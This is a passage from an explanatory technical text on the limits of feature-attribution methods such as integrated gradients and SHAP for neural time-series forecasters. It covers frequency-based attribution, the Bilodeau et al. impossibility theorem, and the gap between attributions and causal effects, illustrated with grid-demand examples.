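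The DLinear results support the same conclusion. For a linear forecaster, integrated gradients and replacing one input at a time give identical attributions when they use the same baseline. Yet when only the top inputs were kept, the replacement method scored 12.4 and integrated gradients scored 19.0. The difference must come from choices such as the baseline or the treatment of signs.

*GNN-VIEW* provides more favourable evidence from its six-hour weather forecasts. It deleted inputs in order of their absolute integrated gradients and compared the effect with deleting them in random order and in order of input size. The second comparison matters because a method could do well simply by picking large inputs. The test never deleted the latest value of the target variable at the target location, because the network copies that value straight to its output and any ranking that put it first would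 have looked good.

Integrated gradients beat both controls, for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for 50 with large errors. However, this test replaced inputs with the training mean, which is also the baseline. The attributions also changed when the developers replaced the network's weights with random ones, so they depend on what the network has learned. Input×Gradient passed the tests too, which fits the earlier sign that this network is nearly linear and therefore easy to explain.

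For a poor forecast of rainfall during Hurricane Laura, the tool gave the largest attributions to pressure patterns and temperature high in the atmosphere. Moisture and wind, which physically drive rain, received little. The developers suspect that the network had learned to associate rain with the large-scale weather pattern. If so, the attributions were faithful to the network, and their mismatch with the physics was useful because it showed what the network had learned.

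### When the signal is a frequency

Some networks respond to a pattern that no single lag contains. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a small classifier by hand so that they knew how it worked. It uses one filter to detect waves of about 1 cycle per second and another for waves of about 4. Integrated gradients highlighted time points at regular intervals, which did not reveal that the classifier was measuring frequency.

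The same problem can arise with the daily cycle of demand. Suppose demand differs from its mean by 1.5·cos(2πi/24) gigawatts at lag i, and a linear forecaster measures the strength of this cycle as

f = (1/12) × Σᵢ cos(2πi/24) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the difference from the mean. The output is 1.5 gigawatts. From a baseline of zeros, lags 12 and 24 each get 125 megawatts, lags 6 and 18 get nothing, and the rest fall in between. An operator could easily read this plot as showing that the network looks for events at two particular hours.

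Kechris and colleagues instead convert the window into frequencies and attribute the output to those. The network still receives ordinary time steps, because the method converts the frequencies back before running it. Completeness still holds, and in the example the 24-hour cycle gets the whole 1.5 gigawatts.

A linear conversion such as the Fourier transform leaves the windows on the straight path unchanged, so the method only groups the slopes differently, much like splitting lag 1 into a level and a change. The conversion also makes new baselines possible, such as today's window with only the daily cycle removed. Kechris and colleagues applied the same idea to a pretrained forecaster by dividing its input into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder.

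*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) ran deletion tests on audio classifiers using both time points and frequencies, and notes that time points may be more informative than frequencies when the signal is brief. A cold front that arrives at 15:00 is one such signal. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) points out that FLEXtime, a method that selects whole frequency bands, cannot show when a frequency mattered because it assumes that the signal's character stays the same throughout the window.

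### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Users often want to know how the forecast would change if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients and SHAP cannot answer this reliably without further assumptions about the network.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. The user has to decide from an attribution which of two descriptions fits the model near the actual input, for example whether the output rises or falls with temperature.

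The table shows why this fails. Its three forecasters depend only on temperature, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Today's temperature is 1 and the baseline is 0. The forecasts are in gigawatts relative to the baseline forecast.

| Forecaster | At 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 (today) | At 1.2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| B | 0 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
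| C | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 |

Forecasters A and B have the same attribution, but slightly warmer weather raises A's forecast and lowers B's. B and C have different attributions even though they respond to a small change in the same way. When there is only one input, completeness makes its attribution equal to the difference between the forecasts at the baseline and at the actual input, and a flexible network's forecast can vary in any way between those two points.

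The general proof builds such pairs for any local behaviour. It requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood of interest and a family of models whose outputs can vary freely outside that neighbourhood, which includes ReLU networks of moderate size. By the theorem, for any decision rule based on the attribution alone, the rates of correct answers under the two descriptions add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than guessing without the attribution. Caraker and colleagues' result concerned rankings that change between retrained models, whereas this one applies even to a single fixed network.

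Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages, in reply to the possible objection that training does not pick the worst case. With suitable baselines and simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them for forecasting. They tested whether the attributions could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

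The result was poor partly because the experiment treated a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. With the mean as the baseline, this fails even for a linear model whenever the feature is below its mean. In the earlier cold-evening example, temperature had an attribution of +0.6 gigawatts, although warmer weather would have lowered the forecast. Using each feature's minimum as the baseline avoids this error, and integrated gradients generally did better with it.

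Several results still hold despite the theorem. Attributions add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast, which is all that completeness guarantees. For a linear forecaster, dividing an attribution by the input's distance from its baseline gives that input's weight. For very small changes to the input, the gradient at the actual window correctly describes how the forecast responds.

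For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and testing it directly by running the network many times. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the question is whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, n random trials have a 1 − 0.6ⁿ chance of detecting this, which is 92% for five trials. The number of trials needed grows quickly when several inputs change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten inputs.

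The grid operator can answer many questions with very few runs of the network. For example, to find out how the forecast would change if the weather were 1 °C warmer, the operator can add 1 °C to every past and forecast temperature and run the network again. This is faster than integrated gradients and answers the question directly, as long as the warmer window is still realistic.

### Why an attribution is not a causal effect

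Even a perfect description of the network does not show what would happen if someone changed demand. Suppose integrated gradients attributes 250 megawatts of a forecast to demand one hour ago. The network may use that reading because it reflects the weather, the time of year and how many factories are running. If the operator had paid some factories to stop for that hour, the lower reading would have lowered the forecast, but actual demand might have risen afterwards as the factories caught up.

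The network was trained on days when nobody intervened, so it responds to a lower reading in the same way whether the cause is mild weather, a faulty meter or a payment to factories. Causal integrated gradients, described earlier, does not solve this problem, because the user has to supply the causal links.

In the Lorenz-63 system, the true slopes are causal effects, because the equations describe how the whole state evolves after any small change to it. Even there, the attributions depend on the user's choice of baseline, whereas a causal effect depends on a specific intervention, such as lowering demand by 100 megawatts between 16:00 and 17:00.

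Ruishan Liu and colleagues made this mistake in work, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, on the rules that decide which patients may join cancer drug trials. They interpreted Shapley values close to zero as showing that a rule had no effect on the measured benefit of the drug, but such values can also result when positive and negative effects cancel in the average.

To estimate what a demand-reduction scheme would achieve, the operator needs data from days when such a scheme ran, preferably days chosen at random.
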